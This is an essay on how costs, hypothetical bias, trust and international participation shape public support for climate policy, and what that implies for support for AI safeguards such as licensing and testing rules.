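Experiencing climate harm has not obviously raised what people will pay for climate policy. EPIC found that 94% of Americans had lived through an extreme weather event such as drought, wildfire or unusual heat in the past year, and about a third had seen their insurance costs rise as a result. This gives some reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would make the public accept high costs, although a sudden catastrophe might affect people differently from a run of hot summers.

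### Prices inside a package of policies

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, used a conjoint experiment to measure how cost and other features affect support for international climate agreements. They showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States four pairs of agreements. The agreements varied at random in their cost to the average household, how countries would divide the bill, how many would join, who would monitor them, and the penalty for missing a target. For Americans, the household cost ran from $53 to $267 a month, equivalent to 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP.

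Cost mattered more than any other feature of an agreement. Compared with an agreement costing 0.5% of GDP, people were 10 percentage points less likely to choose one costing 1%, and about 25 points less likely to choose one costing 2%.

Before the experiment, Bechtel and Scheve asked the same people whether they supported international cooperation to cut emissions "even if this involves significant costs". They later asked each person to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to vote for the specific agreements in a referendum. The table counts answers of 6 or more as support.

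| Country | Support cooperation despite "significant costs" | Support for specific agreements with a stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 45% |
| Germany | 73% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 35% |
| United States | 51% | 32% |

All four majorities disappeared. The general question, which resembles Gallup's question about keeping AI safety rules even if development slows, didn't measure willingness to bear any particular cost. Price can't explain the whole drop, because some agreements had unpopular features, such as only rich countries paying, and the two questions used different scales.

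*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) reports that changing the design of a climate agreement could turn majority opposition into majority support in the three European countries and raise American support from 29% to 47%. In the 2012 draft, much of the gain in support for the most popular design came from cutting its cost from 2% of GDP to 0.5%.

These experiments are a less reliable guide to how much support falls with each extra dollar, because people may have judged a price largely by whether it was high or low among the prices they saw. An extra $10 a month reduced support by 1.7 points in the United States, while an extra £10 reduced it by 6.3 points in the United Kingdom. However, Bechtel and Scheve had raised the price in steps of about $53 for Americans and £15 for Britons, and each step reduced support by about 9 points in both countries. The difference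 may therefore reflect the prices people were shown more than any greater sensitivity to cost among Britons.

In an experiment on another global risk, reported in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, raising the cost of an international vaccination agreement from $1 to $20 per household also reduced support, by 18 points. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) found a 17-point drop when the cost of climate policy rose from the lowest level to the highest, which for Americans meant from $53 to $213 a month. People may value vaccines and climate policy differently, but it seems unlikely that an extra $19 per household matters as much to them as an extra $160 every month.

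AP-NORC's question has the opposite weakness. Each respondent saw one price with nothing to compare it to, and support was about the same at $20 a month as at $10. Conjoint experiments therefore probably exaggerate people's reaction to small sums, while single-price questions probably understate their reaction to large ones. Researchers measuring support for AI safeguards at different prices would face the same problem, so they would do well to use both methods.

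### Visible and hidden costs

Climate policies described without a household cost are much more popular than fees. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reports that 77% of respondents supported regulating carbon dioxide in April 2026 and 78% supported funding renewable energy research. That month, 69% of voters in the Napolitan poll refused to pay $10. In EPIC's poll that summer, 62% said companies should pay a carbon tax.

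Households pay for these policies too. Taxpayers fund subsidies and research, and companies that face a tax or a strict rule pass on at least part of the expense. In *Funding climate action policies* (2020), a Washington University in St. Louis article, Michael Bechtel explains that emissions taxes on industry raise producers' costs and the prices of their goods.

Someone can know that companies will pass on some of the cost of a climate policy and still think that companies should pay first, so support for charging companies doesn't always mean that people have overlooked the hidden cost. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 62% said that oil and gas companies had a great deal or a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change, while 31% said the same of individuals.

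To separate the two explanations, a survey can state the same household cost for different kinds of policy. Kotchen, Boyle and Leiserowitz did this for a carbon tax, a regulation and a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. The type of policy did not significantly affect the average amount people would pay. This suggests that rules get more support than taxes in ordinary polls in large part because those polls leave out the cost.

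The type of policy did affect which groups would pay more. In the working paper, Kotchen and colleagues report that older people would pay less for the tax and the regulation, and richer people would pay more. Republicans would pay less for all three policies. Many of these differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people thought global warming was happening.

People may accept a policy even when its cost is visible. Napolitan News Service found that voters opposed strict rationing of gas, meat and energy by 50% to 36%, and majorities opposed a ban on gas stoves. But voters strongly supported lower highway speed limits and replacing in-person work and meetings with remote ones. Lower speed limits would lengthen highway trips, while many people would want remote work anyway.

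### How much concern explains

Concern about climate change helps predict who will act on it, but not very precisely. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries, and found that belief in climate change had only a small to moderate effect on people's willingness to act in climate-friendly ways.

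By convention, psychologists treat a correlation of about 0.1 as small and 0.3 as moderate. If a population were divided in half by strength of belief, and again by willingness to act, 50% of the stronger believers would be in the more willing half if there were no correlation. That share would be about 53% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 60% with 0.3. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between seeing AI as risky and wanting to slow it down, which would put the share at about 70%.

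*Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues, 2022) found that the strongest of the 15 were whether people thought a measure was fair and whether they thought it would work. Demographic characteristics were weak predictors. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, found that support depended on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions, how they thought it would affect poorer households, and whether they expected their own household to gain or lose.

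These findings fit the model, in which doubts about a safeguard's effect can cancel out even strong concern. But people who already like a policy may call it fair and effective for that reason, which would inflate the correlations. When Bechtel and colleagues told some Europeans that most experts expected a carbon tax to avoid most of the damage from climate change, 57% approved of their country adopting the tax without other countries, compared with 53% of those who were not told this. The effect is small, though one sentence about experts is a weak test of what a real change of mind would do.

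### The low-cost hypothesis

The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer proposed the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that environmental concern guides behaviour mainly where acting on it is cheap and convenient. In an early survey of residents of Munich and Bern, people with stronger environmental attitudes were more likely to sort their waste and shop with the environment in mind, but their attitudes had little connection with how they travelled or used energy at home. *Green and Greenback* (2003) tested the hypothesis on further German survey data, and the results mostly supported it.

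If the hypothesis is right, polls about easy gestures will overstate how well concern predicts support for expensive safeguards. Critics object on statistical grounds that very few people perform demanding acts, and a correlation shrinks when almost everyone does the same thing.

Suppose half the population is concerned about the environment, and 75% of the concerned recycle compared with 25% of the rest. The correlation between concern and recycling is 0.5. If 8% of the concerned give up their cars, compared with about 1% of the rest, the correlation falls to about 0.17, yet in both cases the odds of acting are about nine times as high among the concerned. For this reason, the work that Kaiser and colleagues cite, which found that the link between concern and action did not weaken as costs rose, left out very rare and near-universal acts.

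Bechtel and Scheve's experiment suggests that concern can matter more as household costs rise. Higher costs reduced support much less among people who favored climate cooperation in general than among those who did not, so the gap between the two groups widened. But Bechtel and Scheve identified the first group with the question that mentioned "significant costs", so they had partly selected people who mind costs less.

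The choices in that experiment were also survey answers, so respondents did not have to pay for what they chose. The low-cost hypothesis may therefore still be right about what people do when they have to pay, even if it is wrong about stated support for a costly policy.

### What climate surveys predict for AI safeguards

Testing rules and licences for AI developers are like emissions rules for power plants, because the company pays first and its customers see at most a higher price. Climate surveys suggest that large majorities will continue to support such rules as long as public debate leaves out the household cost. Opinion on data centres already fits this pattern. In EPIC's 2026 poll, 73% wanted data centres to pay for upgrades to the electricity grid, 65% wanted to require them to use clean energy and 62% wanted to limit the building of new ones. People may support these measures out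 of self-interest as well as principle, since 63% were very concerned about the effect of data centres on electricity prices.

Opponents of an AI safeguard can attach a household cost to it at any time, and climate polling gives a rough idea of how far support might then fall. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 56% supported a tax on companies, while 30% supported a $10 monthly fee on households. Suppose an AI safeguard starts with 80% support. If it lost the same proportion of its supporters, support would fall to 43% at $10 a month. If instead the odds of supporting it fell by the same factor, as in the Campbell formula, support would fall to 57%. At $75 a month, the two methods give 26% and 41%. Majority support might therefore survive a small monthly cost, but probably not a large one.

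The climate comparison may be too pessimistic for AI. People can't easily stop buying energy, but many don't pay for AI at all, and higher subscription prices would cost them little unless other businesses passed on their own higher costs. A safeguard funded through general taxation would not have this advantage.

The losses from slower AI progress are hard to see because nobody gets a bill for a delayed medicine, which should help a slowdown keep its support. But those losses can grow each year as the technology falls further behind where it would have been, and people dislike rising costs. When Bechtel and two colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans and Europeans how they would spread the cost of climate policy over time, 58% preferred a constant cost and 12% a rising one, according to WashU. Support for slowing AI could therefore weaken if patients or businesses start to identify specific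 things they are going without.

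## Hypothetical answers and real payments

People who accepted a $10 monthly carbon fee in AP-NORC's survey did not have to pay it. A respondent who expected a bill might have worked out what else the money would buy, or discussed it at home. In a survey she has no reason to do either, and saying yes feels good. In the model of support, she gets the satisfaction of taking a stand (*S*) as soon as she answers, but only imagines the cost (*C*).

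The problem became a legal one after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, as Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Lawyers had to put a cost on cleaning up Alaska's coast and protecting its wildlife. Because people don't buy these things in a market, surveys were one of the few ways to find out what they would pay for them.

### How much people overstate

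Economists measure hypothetical bias by asking people what they would pay for something and then having them, or a similar group, pay for it. They divide the stated amount by the amount paid, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, then dropped comparisons that used different methods for the hypothetical question and the real payment, which left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was still 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. One comparison had a ratio of 25, and a few that high are enough to pull up the mean.

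*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered a larger collection of 87 studies and also found a gap between the mean (2.11) and the median (1.41). Where researchers had not tried to reduce the bias, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58. The median was almost the same for private goods (1.41) as for public goods (1.39), which benefit people whether or not they pay. Several earlier analyses had found more bias for public goods, which include protection from an AI disaster.

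EPIC, for example, estimated that Americans would pay an average of $29 a month for climate policy. Dividing that figure by each ratio gives an idea of what they might really pay.

| Ratio used | Stated sum ÷ real payment | $29 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 28 studies | 1.35 | $21 |
| Median, 87 studies, no attempt to reduce bias | 1.58 | $18 |
| Mean, 87 studies, no attempt to reduce bias | 2.52 | $12 |
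| Mean, 28 studies | 2.60 | $11 |

Murphy and colleagues also found that people exaggerate more when they name larger sums. In their simplest model, the real payment *P* depends on the stated sum *H* as follows:

ln *P* = 0.199 + 0.498 ln *H* + 0.046 (ln *H*)²

For a stated payment of $29, the equation predicts a real payment of about $11. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the same article, which gives a predicted ratio of stated to real payments of about 1 at a stated $10, 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Those ratios imply a real payment of roughly $16 for a stated $29, and the equation gives a ratio of 2, not 1, at $10. The finding that bias grows with the sum is safer to rely on than any particular correction.

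The milder estimates in the table may be more applicable here, because EPIC asked people to accept or reject a stated price, and Murphy and colleagues found less bias with questions that offer a choice than with those that ask people to name a sum. But the experiments in this literature involve things like strawberries, hunting permits and an electric juicer, and buying a juicer once is a poor model for paying a monthly bill.

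Correcting the average amount people say they would pay may do little to change the percentages that politicians quote. If people would really pay half of what they say, real support for a $10 climate fee would equal stated support for a $20 fee. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, stated support was 30% for the $10 fee and 29% for the $20 fee. Hypothetical bias would matter much more if it came from people who said yes but would pay nothing, because stated support would then be too high at every price.

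Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and found several techniques pollsters can use to reduce the bias. According to Crane, warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate, which economists call cheap talk, cut the gap by 41%. Stressing that honest answers mattered cut it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were cut it by 99%.

Those last two figures look too good to rely on, especially given later work on cheap talk. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined 12 articles that had tested a warning and published its wording. Only three found that it clearly worked. The real payments are imperfect evidence too, since they mostly come from experiments where people may know they are being watched. Hu told Crane that he takes them "with a grain of salt".

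### Paying the same for more protection

Scaling stated sums by a ratio cannot correct for insensitivity to scope, in which people state similar sums for very different amounts of protection. In the best-known demonstration, from the early 1990s, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. These answers seem to reflect people's sympathy for drowning birds, or the value they place on being the sort of person who helps, and neither depends much on the number of birds.

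People are prone to the same mistake with AI risk, because few have any feel for the difference between a risk of 1% and a risk of 0.01%. By Jones's arithmetic, removing the first is worth a hundred times as much as removing the second. If people say they would pay $15 a month in either case, then in the model their answers depend only on *S* and not on *E* × *V*, and a government can't use them to decide how much safety to buy.

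Pollsters could cheaply test whether the amount people offer to pay for a safeguard depends on how much danger it would remove. They could tell a random half of a sample that a licensing law would remove a tenth of the danger and the other half that it would remove nine tenths. If both halves offered the same amount, that amount would be a poor measure of how much they valued the law.

People are not always this insensitive to scale. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) reports an experiment on planting rows of trees beside streams and roads in Quebec. Participants in the main real-payment group would pay about C$4 more for every extra 100 metres of trees and about C$12 more for each extra row. People who only stated what they would pay responded to length even more strongly. But each participant judged 12 projects with sizes given in metres, which makes comparison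 easy. A poll with one question about "the risk of losing control of AI" gives people nothing to compare.

### When people believe that their answers count

Some economists argue that whether money changes hands matters less than whether people think their answers will affect what happens. This property is called consequentiality. Vossler and colleagues, building on work by Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, set out four conditions that together make honesty the best policy for a respondent:

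- she cares about the outcome
- the authorities can make her pay
- the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project
- more yes votes make that project more likely

If a respondent's answer affects only the chance that one project goes ahead, answering against her real preference can only make her less preferred outcome more likely.

In a test in Quebec City, 220 volunteers voted yes or no on 12 tree projects at prices from C$10 to C$75. In the main group, a 12-sided die picked one project at the end. Two more dice set the share of yes votes it needed, and if it passed, everyone in the room paid. Three projects passed in the sessions with real payment, and the trees were for real farmland. Another group of 55 voted on the same projects without paying, knowing only that a government agency would see the results.

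For a medium-sized project, the group that didn't pay stated an average of C$59.63, 32% more than the C$45.05 average in the main paying group. Vossler and colleagues also asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. Among those who expected their choices to have more than a weak influence, the difference was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging, but the result comes from 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The belief was also not randomly assigned, so people who trust the authorities to listen may differ in other ways. Vossler and colleagues also warn, in a point that matters for AI, that their result may not hold for hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched political views and may answer strategically.

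A respondent can also believe that a survey will influence policy and still understate what she would pay. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* describes people who expect the government to adopt a policy but doubt that it will deliver what it promises. In the model, this doubt makes it rational for them to offer less than a working policy would be worth to them. Surveys about AI rules may therefore make doubts about regulators look like a lack of interest in safety.

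None of the AI polls described so far meets all four conditions. Most respondents probably care about the outcome, and they may well think that politicians read polls. But Gallup asked about rules in general rather than a single project. The AI Policy Institute came closer with its pairs of policies, but no question named a sum that respondents could be made to pay. In the *Governing Artificial Intelligence* survey, only one opening question mentioned a sacrifice. It asked about working with other countries on global problems in general, "even if this reduces" national sovereignty.

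Polls may be least reliable when respondents expect to influence policy but give up nothing by answering. Someone who wants AI slowed down and expects Congress to see the results has an incentive to choose the strongest option on the list. An AI company employee who wants no rules has an incentive to choose the weakest. Their answers can be used to count the people on each side, but not to measure how much either side would give up.

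The Quebec design would carry over to AI fairly easily. Researchers could give people $100 each and let them vote on whether everyone in the group should pay $10, $25 or $50 towards an independent laboratory that tests AI models. An unpaid group could answer the same questions hypothetically. Comparing the two groups would give a first estimate of hypothetical bias for an AI safeguard, rather than relying on studies of strawberries and trees.

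### Voting for cage-free eggs and buying the others

Cage-free eggs are a good test of whether people buy what they say they support. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched Californian voting precincts with sales records from shops in 2018, when 62% of voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens. That year, only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, and they cost $1.37 more per dozen.

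Drinks containers show a similar pattern to eggs. Vukina and colleagues mention a 1976 vote in Michigan, where 64% backed compulsory deposits on drinks containers when less than 15% of beer purchases were in returnable containers.

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) found a gap between voting and buying even when the same people did both, with real snacks and real money. This rules out the explanation that voters and shoppers are different people, such as vegans who vote but don't buy eggs. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that about 80% of those who had chosen a snack made with caged eggs then voted to ban it for their group. Not knowing which type of egg a snack contained explained a little of the gap, but even when labels made this clear, the share of votes for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points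 higher than the cage-free share of purchases.

Vukina and colleagues favour the explanation that a ban changes what everyone buys, while a purchase changes only what one shopper buys. Suppose a woman would pay one cent to prevent each sale of a dozen eggs from caged hens. In the shop, paying $1.37 extra for cage-free eggs would prevent only one such sale, so she buys the cheaper eggs. But if 1,000 other people also buy them, a ban would be worth about $10 to her and would cost her the same $1.37, so she can consistently vote for it.

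If this reasoning were right, the price would be almost irrelevant in a state of 40 million people, and anyone who minds at all would vote for the ban even if eggs cost $50 a dozen. But climate change affects everyone too, and Bechtel and Scheve found that support for climate agreements dropped steeply as the household cost rose. People who give the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 are also unlikely to add up how much they mind each of millions of cartons.

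Another explanation starts from the fact that one vote rarely decides anything. If *π* is the chance that a person's vote is decisive, she votes yes when

*π* × (*E* × *V* − *C*) + *S* > 0

Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a ballot measure that would protect hens but leave her $500 worse off. Voting for it costs her, on average, a twentieth of a cent, so even slight satisfaction from supporting kindness to hens would outweigh the cost. Economists call this expressive voting, and it would mean that supporting a measure at the ballot costs a voter almost as little as supporting it in a poll.

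Both explanations predict a wider gap in larger groups, since a ban then covers more people and each vote matters less. Paul and colleagues tested this with groups of about five and about fifty, and found a wider gap in the small groups. An electorate is far larger than fifty people, so the result doesn't refute either explanation, but it doesn't support them either. Lusk suggests that people may instead apply more public-minded preferences when voting than when shopping, though he admits that this isn't a very satisfying answer.

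Californians eat about 300 eggs a year each, so at $1.37 a dozen the ban would cost a typical buyer of caged eggs about $34 a year, or less than $3 a month. Majority support at a cost that small would be consistent with the climate surveys. Yet some people in the snack experiment did mind a ban once it applied to them. Between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought none afterwards.

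The mismatch between voting and giving is also less common when people can do both. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical donations and votes for causes such as animal welfare and hunger. Most chose a mixture of private and public action, and only about 20% would vote for a law but give nothing themselves.

Purchases are therefore a poor predictor of votes, and they understate support for a measure, whereas surveys overstate it. Someone predicting the Californian result from egg sales would have expected the ban to lose badly. Similarly, if few customers paid extra for an AI model from a more careful company, that would be weak evidence that voters oppose safety rules.

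### Privacy and a free pizza

The closest comparison from technology is privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which let thousands of students choose a digital wallet for Bitcoin. The researchers offered some of them a free pizza in return for three friends' email addresses. An overwhelming majority accepted, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017). Students who had said they cared more about privacy from the government, the wallet provider or the public behaved essentially like everyone else.

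Students also tended to pick wallets near the top of the list, even when this conflicted with their stated preferences. Giving them more detail about each wallet's privacy features made little difference, and reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that, from what she had seen, firms would generally not gain customers by improving their privacy policies.

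On the sceptical reading, people who say they value privacy don't value it much, and polls about it are of little use. The students did choose freely, and they sold something for the price of a pizza.

The reply is that the experiment measured a response to one particular offer. The students had given their views on surveillance by governments and companies, then had to decide whether to pass on a few friends' addresses within their own university. Many would not have seen this as surveillance, and any loss of privacy fell on the friends. List order also affected which wallet students chose. If they would have chosen a different wallet from a differently ordered list, neither choice is a good measure of what they value. The title of the published version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes how the options were arranged.

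Outside experiments, people often lack a real alternative. Someone who rejects a messaging app's terms can't negotiate better ones and may lose touch with people who use it. Someone too busy to protect her privacy app by app may still welcome a law that protects it by default.

### Fearing AI and using it every day

The same two readings apply to people who say they fear AI and use it daily. There must be many of them in the United States, since 64% of adults say AI is developing too quickly, and some of those adults must use it if more than 36% of all adults do.

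Using AI, even for something as ordinary as recipes, does not necessarily mean that a person's fear of catastrophe is shallow. One person who gave it up would lose something useful and reduce the danger by almost nothing, just as one shopper who pays $1.37 spares only one carton's worth of hens. Some people must use AI at work, and others use it without choosing to because companies build it into search engines and phones. People may also be worried about something other than the assistant that writes their emails, as Second Raven's interviews suggested.

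Daily use is therefore weak evidence of how much people value safety (*V*). The sceptical reading is right that it is better evidence of how much they would lose from safeguards (*C*). Someone who relies on an AI model for her job would lose more from a higher subscription price, a withdrawn product or a long wait for the next version than someone who has never used one. As more people come to depend on AI, support for such safeguards could weaken even if nobody became less afraid.

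How much support weakens would depend on the safeguard. A daily user could keep using her current model under a rule that makes companies test new models before release. A rule that lets a regulator switch off a model in use could interrupt her work, and she might not realize how much she minds until it does.

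## Who pays, who else contributes, and whether the rules are trusted

People also refuse costs they could easily afford, as many Americans did when AP-NORC polled them about a $1 monthly carbon fee. Someone worried about a risk may still reject a small cost because she thinks it falls on the wrong households, doubts that others will do their share, or distrusts whoever would run the scheme.

In each of the 20 countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, about three quarters of people or more agreed that climate change is an important problem. But how concerned people were did not help predict whether they supported the three policies the survey covered in detail: a ban on combustion-engine cars, a green infrastructure programme, and a carbon tax that returns the money as cash. Whether people thought a policy would cut emissions and pollution explained 24% of the variation in support,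 and whether they expected to personally lose from it explained another 15%.

Concern does little to distinguish supporters from opponents when nearly everyone is concerned. Fear of AI probably varies more from person to person, which may be why Bullock and colleagues found a strong link between seeing AI as risky and wanting to slow it down.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also showed randomly chosen respondents a video about the effects of climate change in their own country, a video explaining how the three policies work and whom they would affect, or both. People who saw only the video about effects became more willing to sign a petition and to donate to a campaign against deforestation, but their views on policy hardly changed. The video about the policies raised support for them. A campaign that vividly describes AI disasters may therefore collect signatures without making a licensing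 law more acceptable, unless it also explains what the law would do and who would pay.

### Gaining money and expecting to lose it

France's carbon tax rose from €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, and the government planned to almost double it by 2022. It dropped the plan in November 2018 after mass protests by the Yellow Vests.

A few months later, Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, asked more than 3,000 people about a gentler version, known as a carbon tax and dividend. A tax of €50 per tonne would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and the state would divide the proceeds equally, giving every adult €110 a year. That would cover the extra cost of 1,000 litres of petrol, although higher heating bills would use up some of it. Richer households spend more on fuel, so they would pay more tax than poorer ones and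 get the same amount back.

Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending records that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would. 20% thought the policy would benefit poorer households, 17% thought it would work against pollution and climate change, and 10% approved of it. Before and after the protests, about half of the French public accepted a carbon tax increase when the question did not say how large it would be. That winter's anger probably explains much of the difference in support, but telling respondents about the 11-cent increase may also explain much of it.

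These beliefs were hard to correct because respondents took proper account of bad news about the policy but tended to discard good news. Opponents of the tax and people who felt close to the Yellow Vests discarded good news the most. People who already dislike a tax have a reason to doubt claims that they will gain from it.

When people did change their minds about the tax's effects, though, their support changed a great deal. Douenne and Fabre tested this with variants that paid the dividend only to the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the population. Someone at the 35th percentile of income was equally likely to see the variant for the bottom 40%, which would pay her, and the variant for the bottom 30%, which would not. Because the variant was assigned at random, comparing such people shows how the prospect of a payment affects support. By this method, convincing a person that she would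 gain made her 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. Convincing her that it would cut emissions made her 40 points more likely to accept it.

A correction can therefore strongly affect support among the people who believe it without producing a majority. If an information campaign convinced 10 in every 100 people that they would gain, support would rise by only about 5 percentage points.

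People may not notice a dividend even when they receive one. Canada and Switzerland have both paid carbon tax rebates to households, and in research that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise, Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues found that people in both countries underestimated what they got. Switzerland paid the rebate as a discount of 5.35 francs a month on health insurance, and more than ten years after the scheme began, 85% of respondents did not know about it. In Canada, the rebate exceeded the tax for about 80% of households. Yet shortly after the first rebates went out in 2019, only 55% of respondents in Ontario correctly said that they had received one. On average, people there underestimated the amount by about a third.

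Telling people how much they actually got back did little to raise support. Mildenberger's team gave half of 605 Canadians a mock-up of their own tax return with the rebate prominently shown. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they supported carbon pricing no more than the others did, and they became more likely to think that the tax cost them more than they got back. Supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax, accounted for most of that change. Swiss respondents who learned about their discount liked the existing scheme a little better, but were no more willing to accept a higher tax. Party loyalty seems to have mattered more than money. By May 2020, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario backed carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservative supporters, although the rebate did not depend on how anyone voted.

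The nearest equivalent for AI would be a levy on AI companies that the government paid back to households. Suppose the levy raised a typical household's costs by $5 a month and each household received $8. Based on the French and Canadian results, many people would notice the $5 but overlook the $8 or not believe in it. More visible payments might help, since Mildenberger's team suspected that people failed to notice their rebates partly because the money came as a credit on a tax return or an insurance bill instead of a cheque.

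Majorities of both main American parties think AI is developing too quickly, which gives AI safeguards an initial advantage over the Canadian tax. A safeguard could lose that advantage if one party made it its flagship policy.

### Waiting for others to contribute

Many people will contribute to a common cause only if they believe others are contributing too, which economists call conditional cooperation. *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024) is an interview with the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk about the largest study of it, a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries.

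The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes and another 6% would give a smaller share. Respondents then guessed how many of 100 people in their country would give 1%. The average guess was 43 worldwide, and the average was too low in all 125 countries.

People who guessed that more others would pay were also more willing to pay themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point increase in their own chance of saying yes. If correcting the 26-point underestimate had an effect of the same size, willingness would rise by about 12 points, to 81%. But people who would pay may assume that others are like them, in which case changing people's guesses would not change their willingness.

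The 69% is also hypothetical. Nobody had to pay, and the question didn't mention a specific policy. The four economists told Evans that one cannot simply equate these answers with support for specific proposals, which depends on whether people think a policy is effective and fair and on who backs it. When they checked their question against behaviour in an American sample, people who said they would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they would not. This is good evidence that the question identifies the more generous people, but it does not show how many of them would really give up 1% of their income every month.

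*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a more direct test by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, who ran experiments with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 34% of the others would say yes, which was nearly right, and that 23% would donate, which was far too high. People may underestimate how many others say they will act and overestimate how many do.

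Tiede's team also told some people that 68% of others were willing to contribute. These people reported being more willing to donate, but the information had no clear effect on their actual donations. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a similar result from an experiment in several countries. People who learned how many others in their country shared their belief in climate change became slightly more willing to talk about it, but not to change how they live.

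The 4% figure is probably too pessimistic as a guide to policy. Tiede told Milligan that comparing stated and actual donations has its limits, and that more people might have given with more time and a choice of charity. People who contribute only if others do also have a reason to refuse to donate but still vote for a tax, which makes their neighbours pay too.

### Why China matters to support for AI rules

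Most AI safeguards would be compulsory within a country, so Americans have little reason to worry about whether other Americans would do their share. They may worry instead about whether other countries would.

Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people might accept higher costs for climate policy when other countries act too, because joint action is more likely to achieve the goal and seems fairer. Their experiments support this, although they acknowledge that some other research found no effect of foreign policy on public approval. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that 70% to 93% of people, depending on the country, thought climate policies should be global, while fewer than half chose any national or local level.

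On AI, Americans worry about China more than any other country. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. Some of the conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

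Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, and the participants had heard scripted arguments about AI risk. Many voters don't insist on such a condition, since a majority in Change Research's survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. But the men's answers are useful because they distinguish objecting to acting alone from objecting to regulation.

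The model of support helps explain why an agreement might change their minds. The woman in the earlier example valued a licensing law at $7 a month because she thought it would remove a tenth of an AI risk. If a treaty that also bound Chinese developers would remove three tenths of the risk, it would be worth $17 to her. The treaty would also reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, because a country need not fall behind a rival that slows down with it.

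Participation may matter even more for AI than for climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so every country that cuts its emissions helps a little. A dangerous AI system might do worldwide harm even if only one country allowed companies to build it, so an agreement that left out one of the leading developers could achieve very little. But an AI agreement would need far fewer countries to sign for it to work.

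*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of British adults in one survey doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. But Americans in a July 2023 poll preferred international to national regulation by 41% to 24% after seeing arguments for each.

Someone who says she will accept limits if China does may be setting a condition she expects China never to meet. In a poll, her answer looks the same as that of a person who would really cooperate. Pollsters could better distinguish the two by asking about a law that Congress passes now but that takes effect only when China adopts equivalent rules. A sincere cooperator would have good reason to support it, while someone who dislikes regulation would need a different reason to oppose it.

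### Whom Americans trust with AI

Neither main American party has much credibility on AI. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 39% of adults said neither could be trusted to handle it well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Many people distrust both technology companies and the governments that would regulate them. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. In Britain, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In 2023, 63% of Americans and 66% of Britons thought that regulators understood emerging technologies too poorly to regulate them well.

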